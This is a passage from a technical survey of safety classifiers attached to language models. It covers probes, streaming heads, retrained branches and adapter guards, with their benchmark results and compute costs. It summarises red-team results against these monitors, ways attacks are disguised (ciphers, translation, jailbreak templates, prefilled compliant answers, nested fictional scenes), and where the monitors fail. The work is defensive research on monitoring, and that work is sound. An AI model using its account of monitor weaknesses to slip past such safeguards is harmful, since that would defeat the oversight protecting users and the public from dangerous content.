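where $\mathrm{std}(p)$ is the standard deviation of the probabilities, and $T$ and $c$ are constants. While the probabilities are all similar, $\beta$ is close to zero and every token counts about equally. As they spread out, $\beta$ rises towards 1 and the high-scoring tokens count more. Because a probability can't exceed 1, no token can count more than $e^{1/T}$ times as much as another. That limit is 2.7 at $T = 1$ and about 22,000 at $T = 0.1$. Weights based on logits have no such limit.

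### Offline tests on attacks by red-teamers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, joining the hidden states of all its layers into one vector per token. They used probabilities from a separate classifier fine-tuned from the same model as labels, though plain yes-or-no labels worked about as well. They trained on about a quarter of their exchanges, and adding more didn't help. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a moving average, so the server stores only one number between tokens.

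The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, none of whom had contributed to the training data, tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The team set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. An attack counted as successful if a language model graded the response as harmful and the classifier never flagged it.

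The attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, lower than against the smallest separate classifier and almost as low as against one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was about three times the size. The test probably makes all the classifiers look somewhat better than they are, because a flag counts as a successful defence even if it comes after the user has received the harmful part. The team acknowledges that its method may underestimate attack success. The attacks were also a fixed set, so nobody was adapting them to the probe.

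The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although all of them refused the same share of WildChat. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* links the keyword errors described in the previous section to harmless expert discussions, which often contain the same terms as harmful requests. It proposes training the probe to require evidence from several parts of the text. In the researchers' own tests on CBRN data, a probe trained this way consistently did better than other streaming probes.

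Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also tested the probe with parts of their method removed. Averaging and softmax weights each improved the probe, and it did best with both. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. The team also tried training on the highest probability reached so far, which matches how the server uses the scores. With this loss, only the highest-scoring position affects the probe's weights, which can make training difficult. The loss did worse than the softmax version, even when the team introduced the maximum gradually.

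Using fewer layers also raised the attack success rate. This seems to conflict with Ant Group's results, where SingProbe worked well with only the last layer. Adding two more layers raised its AUROC for responses in the streaming test from 0.977 to 0.982, and using up to eight brought little further gain. The difference may be partly because SingProbe uses attention to combine information across tokens, while the Anthropic probe is a weighted sum. The measures also differ, since the Ant Group team used AUROC, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a fixed refusal rate of 0.1%.

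### Measuring when a head reacts

Most test sets can't show whether a head reacts at the right time. The *SingProbe Technical Report* points out that most unsafe responses in these sets become harmful near the start. A head could therefore score well by recognising a harmful prompt and flagging whatever comes next. To address this, the Ant Group team built SingStreamBench, which has 210 manually checked exchanges, and a larger version with 2,428.

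The team split each response into sentences and had a language model, Kimi-K2.6, judge the text up to the end of each sentence. They took the first prefix judged unsafe as the start of the harm. Some exchanges pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, or a harmless opening with a harmless continuation, and the head's score should stay below the threshold throughout these. Others have a long harmless opening before the harmful part, background text in the prompt, or one harmful question among several harmless ones.

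The team trained SingProbe and three alternatives on the same data, with the same architecture and guarded model (Ling-3.0-flash), changing only the training method. One alternative weighted all tokens equally, one used the loss from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and one used the method of Kelp, an earlier attached head from Alibaba.

The F1 figures in the table cover eight ordinary response test sets. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged cases that are harmful and the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. In the nine-exchange example in the first section, a threshold of 0.25 flags six exchanges, including all four harmful ones, which gives an F1 of 0.80. The AUROC figures are averages over both versions of SingStreamBench and FineHarm. Response-level AUROC uses the highest token score in each response as that response's score. Token-level AUROC measures how well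 the scores separate tokens in the harmful part from tokens in harmless text.

| Training method or classifier | F1, responses | AUROC, responses | AUROC, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.854 | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* loss | 0.865 | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp | 0.863 | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.873 | 0.989 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict setting | 0.849 | 0.964 | 0.889 |

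Softmax weights helped the head find the harmful part of a response, raising the token AUROC from 0.923 to 0.948. SingProbe's adaptive weights added only 0.0003 more. They did better than softmax weights on the 210 checked exchanges and worse on the larger set, so early noise seems to have done little lasting damage in this setting. Of the four heads, Kelp was the best at telling harmful responses from harmless ones but the worst at locating the harm.

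SingProbe's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream is less certain. Kimi-K2.6 helped label SingProbe's training data and set the boundaries in SingStreamBench, so the benchmark may favour heads trained on that data. On FineHarm, which another team built, SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream both had a token AUROC of 0.955.

All four heads flagged about 0.01% of responses in a test of false positives. The prompts were mostly mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions, which seldom resemble harmful requests, so the test provides little evidence about borderline cases.

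The team also had each guarded model write its own responses to prompts from three safety benchmarks. These responses had no labels, so the team compared each classifier with the majority vote of three others. On Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe reached an average F1 of 0.645, against 0.596 for the best separate classifier. On the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, it reached 0.473, below all three separate classifiers, which scored between 0.518 and 0.585. These scores measure agreement between classifiers, which could all share an error. But they suggest that a head may be a poor substitute for a separate classifier when the guarded model is small. Ant Group has trained versions of SingProbe for 29 open-weight models, so other teams can check whether the same pattern appears in those models.

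### Forecasting harm from a harmless opening

A high score on a harmless opening counts as an error in SingStreamBench, but it may be a useful warning that the response could become unsafe. The Ant Group team took 500 prompts with harmless response openings, recorded SingProbe's score at the end of each opening, and generated eight continuations from each. A separate classifier judged 12% of the continuations unsafe overall, 2% in the group with the lowest scores, and 43% in the group with the highest.

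The team concludes that the hidden states contain information about what the model is likely to write next. A simpler possible explanation is that the head responded partly to the harmful prompt, since 350 of the 500 openings came from exchanges that had originally become unsafe. A follow-up test reduces this concern by using 16 openings from which both safe and unsafe continuations were common. For each opening, the team generated 24 different passages of 64 tokens and continued each passage eight times. Discarding the highest-scoring half of the passages lowered the share of unsafe continuations from about 76% to 53%. However, 16 openings is a small sample, and the labels again came from another classifier.

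A provider using such forecasts has to decide what to do when a response is flagged. If the server stops every flagged response, it will also stop many that would have remained harmless, including more than half of the continuations in the highest-scoring group.

### Finer labels and a running memory

In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a head with labels for both tokens and sentences, using a technique called label disambiguation. They claim the best results to date on the XSTest and SafeRLHF datasets, with about 99% fewer parameters than LlamaGuard, a widely used separate classifier. According to Liu and colleagues, *ShieldHead* also uses its scores to remove risky candidate tokens at each decoding step.

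*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba head trained on labelled segments. The training loss applies only to selected tokens near the end of each segment, where the head has information about the whole passage. The text training data contain 228,592 examples, of which Alibaba annotated 157,497.

PGuard learns which layers to use. For each token, it computes a score for every layer $i$ from that layer's hidden state, converts the scores into weights, and mixes the states:

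$$g_{t,i} = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t^{(i)}}}{\sum_j e^{q^\top h_t^{(j)}}}, \qquad x_t = \sum_i g_{t,i}\, h_t^{(i)}$$

Here $q$ is a learned list of weights. If three layers score 2, 1 and 0, they contribute 67%, 24% and 9% of the mixture. The Alibaba team first trains this step on many layers and then keeps three, which for Qwen3.5-9B are layers 20, 24 and 28. The proportions of these three layers can still change from token to token.

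The stateless version of PGuard classifies each mixture $x_t$ separately. Two other versions also store information from earlier tokens. One keeps several moving averages of the hidden states, some fast and some slow, and uses attention to combine them with the current token. The other uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network whose memory $c_t$ changes at every token:

$$c_t = (1-u_t)\odot c_{t-1} + u_t \odot \hat c_t$$

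Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number, and $\hat c_t$ is the proposed new content. This update resembles the moving average in the previous section, but the network calculates a new $u_t$ for each token. The network can therefore keep earlier evidence of harm almost unchanged while the model writes harmless text.

The table gives PGuard's average F1 in the Alibaba team's tests. The last column covers prompts about cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

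| PGuard version | Responses, Qwen3-8B | Responses, Qwen3.5-9B | Cyber and CBRN prompts, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0.815 | 0.795 | 0.833 |
| Moving averages | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.773 |
| GRU | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.789 |

Memory improved the results on responses by 3 to 6.5 points, although a different version did best on each model. On the cyber and CBRN prompts, the stateless version, which has no memory, did best. The separate classifiers scored 0.830 (Qwen3Guard-Stream), 0.866 (the non-streaming Qwen3Guard) and 0.881 (YuFeng-XGuard) on responses.

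Of the unsafe responses that PGuard detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. This figure leaves out the responses that PGuard missed, and harm often begins near the start of responses in ordinary test sets like the ones used. The result therefore doesn't show that PGuard can leave a long harmless opening unflagged and then flag the text when it becomes harmful.

The versions with moving averages also gave steadier scores. On one benchmark, about 93% of the responses they flagged had at least 50 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5, compared with 60–69% for the stateless versions. But steadier scores aren't necessarily more accurate, because a moving average also prolongs wrong scores.

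PGuard's versions wrongly flagged between 4.2% and 7.1% of harmless responses to risky-sounding prompts on average, while both Qwen3Guard versions, WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard flagged 1.6% or less. Two other separate classifiers did as badly as PGuard or worse. This resembles the Anthropic result on benign science, where the head also caught nearly as many harmful exchanges as good separate classifiers but raised more false alarms on borderline text.

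Performance on ordinary traffic is harder to judge. PGuard flagged 4.4–5.4% of WildChat responses, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The two figures are not comparable, because PGuard detects 29 kinds of content, including insults and pornography, while the Anthropic probe detects only CBRN information. Some of the responses PGuard flagged may also have been harmful.

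### Scoring by distance

Liu and colleagues avoid the labelling problem by not using responses to fit their detector. TrajGuard collects hidden states from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions and computes the centre and spread of each group. During decoding, it measures how far the current hidden state is from each centre:

$$r_t = d_{\text{harmless}}(h_t) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t)$$

Each $d$ is the squared distance from the state to a group's centre, divided by that group's variance and extended to many dimensions. In one dimension, suppose the harmless group has centre 0 and variance 1, and the harmful group has centre 4 and variance 4. A state at 3 gives $9 - 0.25 = 8.75$, which indicates harm, while a state at 1 gives $1 - 2.25 = -1.25$, which does not.

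TrajGuard depends on 18,000 labelled instructions, although Liu and colleagues call it training-free. If both groups had the same spread, $r_t$ would be a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant, which is what a linear probe computes. The main difference is that TrajGuard calculates its weights directly from the two groups rather than through repeated training steps.

TrajGuard reads eight layers, removes outlier scores, averages the rest over eight tokens, and applies a moving average. If the result stays above a threshold for three consecutive tokens, the server pauses decoding and runs a judge to check whether the text is harmful. By default, the judge is the guarded model itself with a special prompt. If the judge classifies the text as safe, the score returns to its starting value and decoding continues.

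The tests covered 12 kinds of jailbreak and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate from between 52% and 75% without a defence to between 2% and 10%. It intervened after about 18 to 33 tokens for most kinds of attack, but took about 86 for DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested fictional scenes.

Much of TrajGuard's precision comes from the judge. TrajGuard raised the false-positive rate on harmless prompts by 1.0 percentage point with the judge and by 18.4 points without it. A judge that checked the text every 40 tokens, without any distance scores, also added 1.0 point but caused about four times the delay. The distances are therefore useful mainly for deciding when to call the judge. The comparison didn't measure attack success, so it doesn't show how many attacks the distances would stop alone.

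The comparison with separate classifiers favours TrajGuard because Liu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard only to filter prompts, although both can also check responses. Even so, Qwen3Guard did slightly better on Mistral-7B, with an attack success rate of 9% compared with TrajGuard's 10%.

### Independent comparisons

Nearly all of these comparisons come from the team that built the winning method. The clearest exception is Ant Group's test of the *Constitutional Classifiers++* loss, which used a different guarded model and Ant Group's own data and found that softmax weights beat equal weights. Ant Group had no stake in making a competitor's method look good, so this result is fairly strong support for the loss. But Ant Group used SingProbe's architecture and three layers, so it did not test the Anthropic probe itself.

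The Alibaba team compared PGuard with four other attached methods, but not with SingProbe or the Anthropic probe. Three of the four ran on different guarded models from PGuard's, so the differences in scores may come partly from the models. The fourth, NExT-Guard, ran on Qwen3-8B, as PGuard did, and reached an average F1 of 0.634 on responses, against 0.815 for the stateless PGuard. Official settings for NExT-Guard were unavailable, so the team did its own calibration.

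SingProbe's average of 0.873 and PGuard's best average of 0.863 don't show which head is better, because the two papers report very different results for the same classifier on a benchmark of the same name. On responses to XSTest prompts, the Ant Group team reports an F1 of 0.59 for WildGuard, a separate classifier, and the Alibaba team reports 0.91.

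## Retraining the last layers as a classifier

A retrained branch starts as a copy of the guarded model's last layer or last few layers, which the provider then trains to classify. By contrast, most of the heads in the previous two sections start from random or zero weights and learn from labelled examples to classify hidden states. In the invented model with 32 layers, a typical layer has roughly 200 million weights, compared with 4,097 numbers in a linear probe. The branch also has its own attention, so it can combine evidence from any part of the prompt.

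### How the branch works

Suppose the provider copies only layer 32. A 500-token prompt passes through layers 1 to 31 once. The original layer 32 and the output layer use the resulting hidden states to produce the first token of the response, while the copy processes the same hidden states with its retrained weights.

The branch outputs its classification as a word. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question to the prompt asking whether the dialog contained information enabling biological harm. They warned that such content might be disguised as fiction or hidden behind code words, and also asked for restraint. They ended the text with the start of an answer, "The dialog was", which the branch had to complete with "harmful" or "not". If the branch assigns a probability of 0.30 to "harmful" and 0.10 to "not", a provider can use 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75 as the score.

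The training loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct word. Training changes only the copied layers, so the original path produces the same response with or without the branch.

The question alone is a weak classifier. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-7B answered a similar question appended to the text, without any training. The model's answers had an AUROC of 0.76 on harmful prompts and 0.57 on harmful responses. A trained linear probe on the same model reached 0.90 on both.

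### Which keys and values the branch can reuse

The question's tokens also have to pass through layers 1 to 31. There they can attend to the prompt's cached keys and values, because the branch and the original path share the weights that produced them.

At layer 32 the branch can't use the stored keys and values, because training has changed the weights that compute them. It has to compute its own for all 500 prompt tokens. In the invented model these are 2,048 numbers per token, or about 2 MB for the prompt, compared with 66 MB for the full cache. To compute its keys and values, the branch needs the hidden state that left layer 31 at every prompt token, which the server normally discards. The server must therefore run the branch during prefill or use another 4 MB to save those states.

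If a new request begins with text the server has already processed, the prefix cache normally holds only the original model's keys and values for that text. Unless the server has also stored the branch's keys and values, it must process the old text again to classify the request.

A branch made from copies of the last four layers can reuse the keys and values of layers 1 to 28 but must compute those of its own four layers. From the second copied layer onwards, the input also differs from the original layer's, so even a layer with unchanged weights would produce different keys and values.

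### Training the production model instead

A provider could avoid the extra layers by training the production model itself to classify. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança et al., 2024) describes an earlier method of this kind, Self-Guard, which fine-tunes a chat model to review its own responses and tag harmful ones. But such training can change the model's answers to unrelated questions.

Krishna and colleagues measured such side effects for a related kind of training. They trained Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training, to prefer harmless answers. They compared this with training a copy of its last two layers in the same way and using that copy to generate the response only when a classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. MT-Bench and MMLU measure general ability. StrongREJECT measures how much a model helps with harmful requests, and JailbreakBench measures how often it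 responds safely to them.

| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Whole model trained | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Copied layers, used for unsafe prompts | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 |

Training the whole model made it much safer but lowered its MT-Bench score by 10%. Using the copied layers improved safety less but left the score unchanged, because the original layers still answered ordinary prompts. When the copied layers answered every prompt, the score fell by 8%, almost as much as when the whole model was trained.

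These copied layers change what the user receives, so they are not an attached head in the sense used here. The experiment also trained models to answer differently rather than to classify, so it doesn't show how much harm joint training of a classifier would do. But it does show that safety training on shared weights can do substantial harm, at least in a model of this size.

### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

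Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested retrained branches on XL, the largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. They compared the branches with probes on XL and with separate classifiers built from four smaller models, L, M, S and XS, which needed roughly 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% of XL's compute. They also trained all of XL as a classifier, to see how much a branch loses by keeping most layers fixed.

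The training set had about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all of them from a constitution, as in Sharma and colleagues' work. The pipeline then disguised many prompts by translating them, encoding them in ciphers, inserting them into jailbreak templates, or adding the beginning of a compliant answer. Each classifier trained on the data once, in about 2,200 batches of 32 prompts.

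Early trials showed that the best learning rate depended strongly on the number of layers being trained, and that a poorly chosen rate did less harm when batches were small. The team set the rate in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so a branch made from the last tenth of the model was trained at ten times the rate used for the full model.

The harmful half of the test included about 4,000 dangerous biology questions under various disguises, some of which did not appear in the training data. The other 2,500 prompts came from the red-teamers who had attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and the team kept only those that had drawn a response from the model that an output classifier judged harmful. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a collection with many requests that sound dangerous but aren't, so false-positive rates on this test are likely to be well above those on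 ordinary traffic.

The team scored each classifier by the log-space AUROC introduced in the first section. Its logarithmic axis gives false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as those from 1% to 10%. Suppose classifier A catches 60% of harmful prompts throughout the lower range and 90% throughout the upper one, while B catches 40% and 92%. On an ordinary axis, the upper range is ten times as wide, and both classifiers average 87%. On the logarithmic axis, scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.66. Random guessing would score about 0.02.

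A branch with one retrained layer did about as well as L, the separate classifier a quarter of XL's size, and came close to the fully trained XL. The best probes, the suffix probe and the moving average, performed between S and M. The suffix probe and the branch both used an appended question, so the question can't explain the gap between them. Training could change how the branch attended to the prompt, whereas the probe could only learn to weight the numbers in one finished hidden state. The training methods also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to attention alone.

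The team also retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear improvement over retraining only the last one. All these branches performed slightly worse than the fully trained model, and they differed from one another no more than runs with the training data in a different order did. One likely reason is that the last layers already receive most of the information they need. In the team's early probing experiments, linear probes stayed accurate up to the final layer. With only three data orders per setting, the team could have missed a small benefit from retraining more layers.

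The comparison with smaller models may somewhat favour the branch. The team acknowledges that the small models could become the better option if they were trained on much more data or trained to imitate a larger classifier. The branches with 2 to 16 layers also started from a version of XL already trained as an assistant, while the small classifiers started from base models.

A more serious limit is that nobody attacked the branches directly. The red-teamers had targeted Claude 3.5 models and knew nothing about the branches, which the team later trained on the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The test therefore measures how the branches handle attacks designed for another system. An attacker who could see when a branch blocked a request might find ways around it that this test missed. The team says that attacks aimed at the classifiers are necessary before anyone relies on them.

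The results also cover only one family of models and one kind of harm, and the branches classified only prompts. The team chose prompts because they make up most of the tokens a provider processes, and because a prompt classifier receives the same text as the guarded model. Moving the method to responses would take more than new training data, because to score a response at every token, the server would have to append the question after each one and run it through the whole model again. A branch for streaming would need to output a score directly from each hidden state, like the heads in the previous section.

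Anthropic's later publications cover probes more than branches. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a search through many approaches that ended in a two-stage system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports on linear probes, both alone and combined with separate classifiers.

### A worse loss but better detection

In the 2025 experiment, the team measured each classifier's loss on the last 100 batches of training, about 3,200 synthetic prompts that the classifier had not seen. The branches had a much higher loss than fully trained models with the same test performance, which is hard to explain. Their loss was similar to that of much smaller models, which did far worse on the test. A developer who chose between classifiers by this loss would have rejected the branch.

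Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think that the branch generalises better because it is part of a larger model. The synthetic prompts resemble one another, so a small model can learn to classify them well. But the test contains unfamiliar disguises and prompts written by people, for which the large model's hidden states may be more useful than extra training on the synthetic data.

Part of the difference could also come from the measures. The loss depends on how confident the classifier is, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a classifier gives every harmful prompt a 0.6 probability of being harmful and every harmless one 0.4, its average loss is 0.51. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the loss would be 0.01. The AUROC is 1 in both cases. A branch with only one trainable layer might rank prompts well but give less extreme probabilities.

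Measuring the branch's AUROC on new synthetic prompts could distinguish between these explanations. If the branch ranked those prompts as poorly as the small models did, its good test results would have to come from better generalisation. If it ranked them well, its high loss would mostly reflect cautious probabilities. Without that comparison, the team's explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Adapters that reuse the guarded model

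An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a fixed model. Many guards use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

Here $A$ has $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $r$ of 32, training adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

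Adapter-based guards look similar but reuse very different things from the guarded model. LoRA-Guard uses the model's weights a second time. Disentangled Safety Adapters, from Krishna and colleagues at Apple, read its hidden states. A third design, from *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues at IBM, 2025), reads its stored keys and values.

| Design | What it reuses | What it must compute |
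|---|---|---|
| Retrained branch | Output of the shared layers for every prompt token | Copied layers for the prompt, and shared and copied layers for the question |
| LoRA-Guard | Weights | Every layer for the whole text |
| Disentangled Safety Adapters | Hidden states from one or all layers | A probe or a small parallel network |
| Activated LoRA | Keys and values of the prompt at every layer | Every layer for a few added tokens and the answer |

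#### LoRA-Guard

Elesedy and colleagues at Samsung designed LoRA-Guard for phones, which have little memory for a second model. The phone runs the chat model as usual to write a response. To check a text, it switches on the adapters, runs the text through the model again and applies a linear layer to the result. The adapters change the queries and keys in the attention layers, which changes the hidden states after the first adapted layer, so the guard can't reuse the stored results of the first pass. LoRA-Guard avoids storing a second model but still needs a second forward pass, which makes it a separate classifier by the definition in the first section.

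The Samsung team trained LoRA-Guard on BeaverTails-30k, a set of prompts and responses with human labels for 14 kinds of harm. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, averaged over all possible miss rates. On the dataset's test set, LoRA-Guard scored between 0.94 and 0.95 on three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that was not trained on this dataset, scored 0.88 and 0.89 in its two sizes. But Llama Guard 3 flagged only 3% of the harmless cases, compared with 11–16% for LoRA-Guard.

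The advantage disappeared on prompts from another source. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, LoRA-Guard scored 0.85–0.86, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.88 and 0.94. At the fixed threshold, LoRA-Guard missed nearly half of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 about a fifth. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of around 50% for LoRA-Guard on this set, which is doubtful because the published precision and miss rates imply less than 20% if all the guards were tested on the same prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, every version of both guards scored 0.40 or lower.

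The LoRA-Guard result most relevant to attached heads comes from a simpler version without adapters. The team trained only the linear layer on the unchanged model's output, which amounts to a probe and needs no second pass. This version's AUPRC was 0.91–0.93, only two or three points below the full LoRA-Guard. At the team's threshold, it flagged 30–38% of harmless cases but missed fewer harmful ones than the full LoRA-Guard, so part of the difference in false positives comes from where the threshold was set. The team did not report this version's results on the two outside datasets.

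#### Disentangled Safety Adapters

Krishna and colleagues compared three classifiers of increasing size, each attached to the guarded model. The simplest is a linear probe on one layer. The second passes the hidden states of every layer through a chain of small networks. The third, a side network, is a smaller copy of the guarded model, with hidden states one sixteenth as long and half as many attention heads. It runs alongside the guarded model and receives that model's hidden states at every layer. The team first trained the side network to imitate the guarded model's predictions on ordinary text, then trained it to classify. None of the three classifiers appends a question to the text, so the guarded model processes the text exactly as it would without them.

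The table gives AUROC for detecting harmful prompts (AEGIS2.0), harmful responses (BeaverTails) and factual errors in summaries (SummEdits). The small separate classifier is about the size of the side network, and the large one is a fine-tuned copy of the guarded model.

| Classifier | Prompts, Qwen2.5-7B | Responses, Qwen2.5-7B | Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | Prompts, Mistral-7B | Responses, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Mistral-7B |
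|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small separate classifier | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Linear probe | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Chain of small networks | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Side network | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Large separate classifier | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The side network was the best attached head in every column. Its lead over the small separate classifier was large only for summaries, where the classifier has to compare two texts in detail. The team's reported improvement of up to 53% comes from the summary results. For harmful prompts and responses, the lead was three points.

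On Qwen, the side network even beat the large separate classifier on prompts and responses. The large classifier may not have trained well, because a fine-tuned copy of the whole model should do at least as well as a linear probe on its hidden states, and here it barely did. Training was unstable on Mistral and a third model, Gemma2-9B, so the team ran every setting three times and kept the run with the best validation result. On these two models, the large classifier did slightly better on all three tasks. A side network seems to come close to a full-size guard on data like its training data. The tests didn't include jailbreaks written to fool a guard, and ordinary AUROC is a poor guide to performance at false-positive rates below 1%.

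Krishna and colleagues used their copied last layers only to write safer responses. They never trained these layers to detect harm, which would have been a natural second test of Anthropic's branch.

#### Activated LoRA

An ordinary LoRA adapter changes the keys and values of every token, so a server that switches one on after the prompt has to process the whole prompt again. Greenewald and colleagues apply the adapted weights only from a chosen position onwards. If the adapter starts at token $s$, the keys at each layer are

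$$k_t = \begin{cases} x_t W^K & t < s \\ x_t (W^K + \Delta^K) & t \ge s \end{cases}$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $\Delta^K$ is the low-rank change. Queries and values follow the same rule. Since later tokens can't affect earlier ones, every hidden state before token $s$ is identical to the guarded model's, and the adapter can read the whole prompt from the cache. To check a prompt, the server appends a few tokens that switch the adapter on, and the adapted model answers "Y" for a jailbreak or "N" for none.

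The branch runs one or a few new layers over every prompt token, while Activated LoRA runs all layers, with adapted weights, only over the tokens added after the prompt. Activated LoRA doesn't need any hidden states that the server would normally discard. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a version for the serving program vLLM that labels stored blocks of keys and values with the adapter's identity only after the adapter has switched on, so the guarded model can also begin its response from the safety check's blocks if the check processes the prompt first.

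Greenewald and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector of each kind on Granite 3.2 8B, an IBM model, to recognise prompts that try to manipulate the model socially. They tested both detectors on 3,282 prompts from datasets not used to train either one.

| Detector | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated LoRA | 92.5% | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 94.3% | 10.2% | 1.1% |

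Activated LoRA missed about a third more jailbreaks than the ordinary adapter. The IBM team describes the difference between the two as very small, which is true of accuracy, but the miss rate matters more for a safety classifier. An ordinary adapter can change how the model represents the prompt, gathering useful information in the keys and values before the answer begins. Activated LoRA has to work with the guarded model's original representation, and the team found that it sometimes needs a higher rank to compensate.

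Other tasks did not show a consistent loss. Across seven tasks and four models, the median difference between the two kinds of adapter was zero. Only one of the tasks was about harmful content, classifying hate speech in Bengali, and Activated LoRA was more accurate on it with all four models.

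## How much compute and time the shared forward pass saves

An attached head needs far less arithmetic than a separate classifier, but a provider also has to consider the delay for the user, the memory and data movement on the server, and the resources needed for training. For example, a probe with an appended question needs much less arithmetic than a large separate classifier but may keep the user waiting longer.

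### Arithmetic per token

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A probe on all $L$ layers of a model with hidden states of length $d$ has $Ld$ weights, so it needs $2Ld$ operations per token. A language model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ operations per token, not counting the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues worked this out for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion weights. They assumed 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, which gives about 377,000 operations. A separate guard with 4 billion weights needs 8 billion operations, or about 21,000 times as many. The released Gemma model appears to be larger than they assumed, with 62 layers and hidden states of 5,376 numbers. The probe would then need

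$$2 \times 62 \times 5{,}376 \approx 667{,}000$$

operations, and the guard about 12,000 times as many. The correction hardly matters in practice, because even the higher figure is only about 0.001% of the 54 billion operations that the guarded model performs for each token.

More complex heads still take little compute. Kramár and colleagues pass each hidden state through a small network with two layers of 100 units. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that takes about 840,000 operations, roughly 100 times as many as a linear probe on one layer. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the Ant Group team's head has 2.2 million weights for a guarded model with 0.6 billion and 12.1 million for one with 753 billion. The head's share of the guarded model's weights falls from 0.4% to 0.002%, so attaching a head saves the most when the guarded model is large.

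### Anthropic's illustrative overheads

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the following costs in their 2025 comparison, as percentages of the guarded model's compute.

| Classifier | Overhead | Marked as illustrative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt's own tokens | 0.1% | yes |
| Probe with an appended question | 3% | no |
| One retrained layer with an appended question | 4.25% | yes |
| Largest of the smaller separate models | 25% | no |

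The compute needed to run a probe or one layer depends on how many layers the model has and how wide they are. Anthropic keeps those details confidential for commercial reasons, so the team used invented values. The unmarked figures are also approximate, because the actual compute depends on prompt length.

The figures for the two methods that add a question fit a simple calculation. A question of 100 tokens adds 3% to a prompt of about 3,300 tokens. Retraining one layer adds another 1.25 percentage points, which is one layer's share of an 80-layer model. Most of the branch's compute would then come from the question. The 0.1% for a probe is about 80 times the estimate for Gemma, so it is large enough to include a lot of computation that the simple formula omits.

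### The cost of a cascade

A cascade uses a cheap classifier on all traffic and a costlier one only on the exchanges that the cheap one escalates. Its cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $C_2$ the cost of the second stage if it processed everything, and $f$ the share that the first stage escalates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate $f$ from harmless examples only, because they assume that harmful ones make up a negligible part of real traffic.

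Suppose a probe costs 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, escalates 5.5% of exchanges, and passes them to a separate classifier that costs 25%:

$$0.1\% + 0.055 \times 25\% \approx 1.5\%$$

This calculation is illustrative because it combines two compute figures from the 2025 experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet models with the 5.5% from Anthropic's later test on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In this example, the second stage accounts for more than 90% of the total compute, so halving the escalated share would nearly halve the total, while reducing the probe's compute would save almost nothing.

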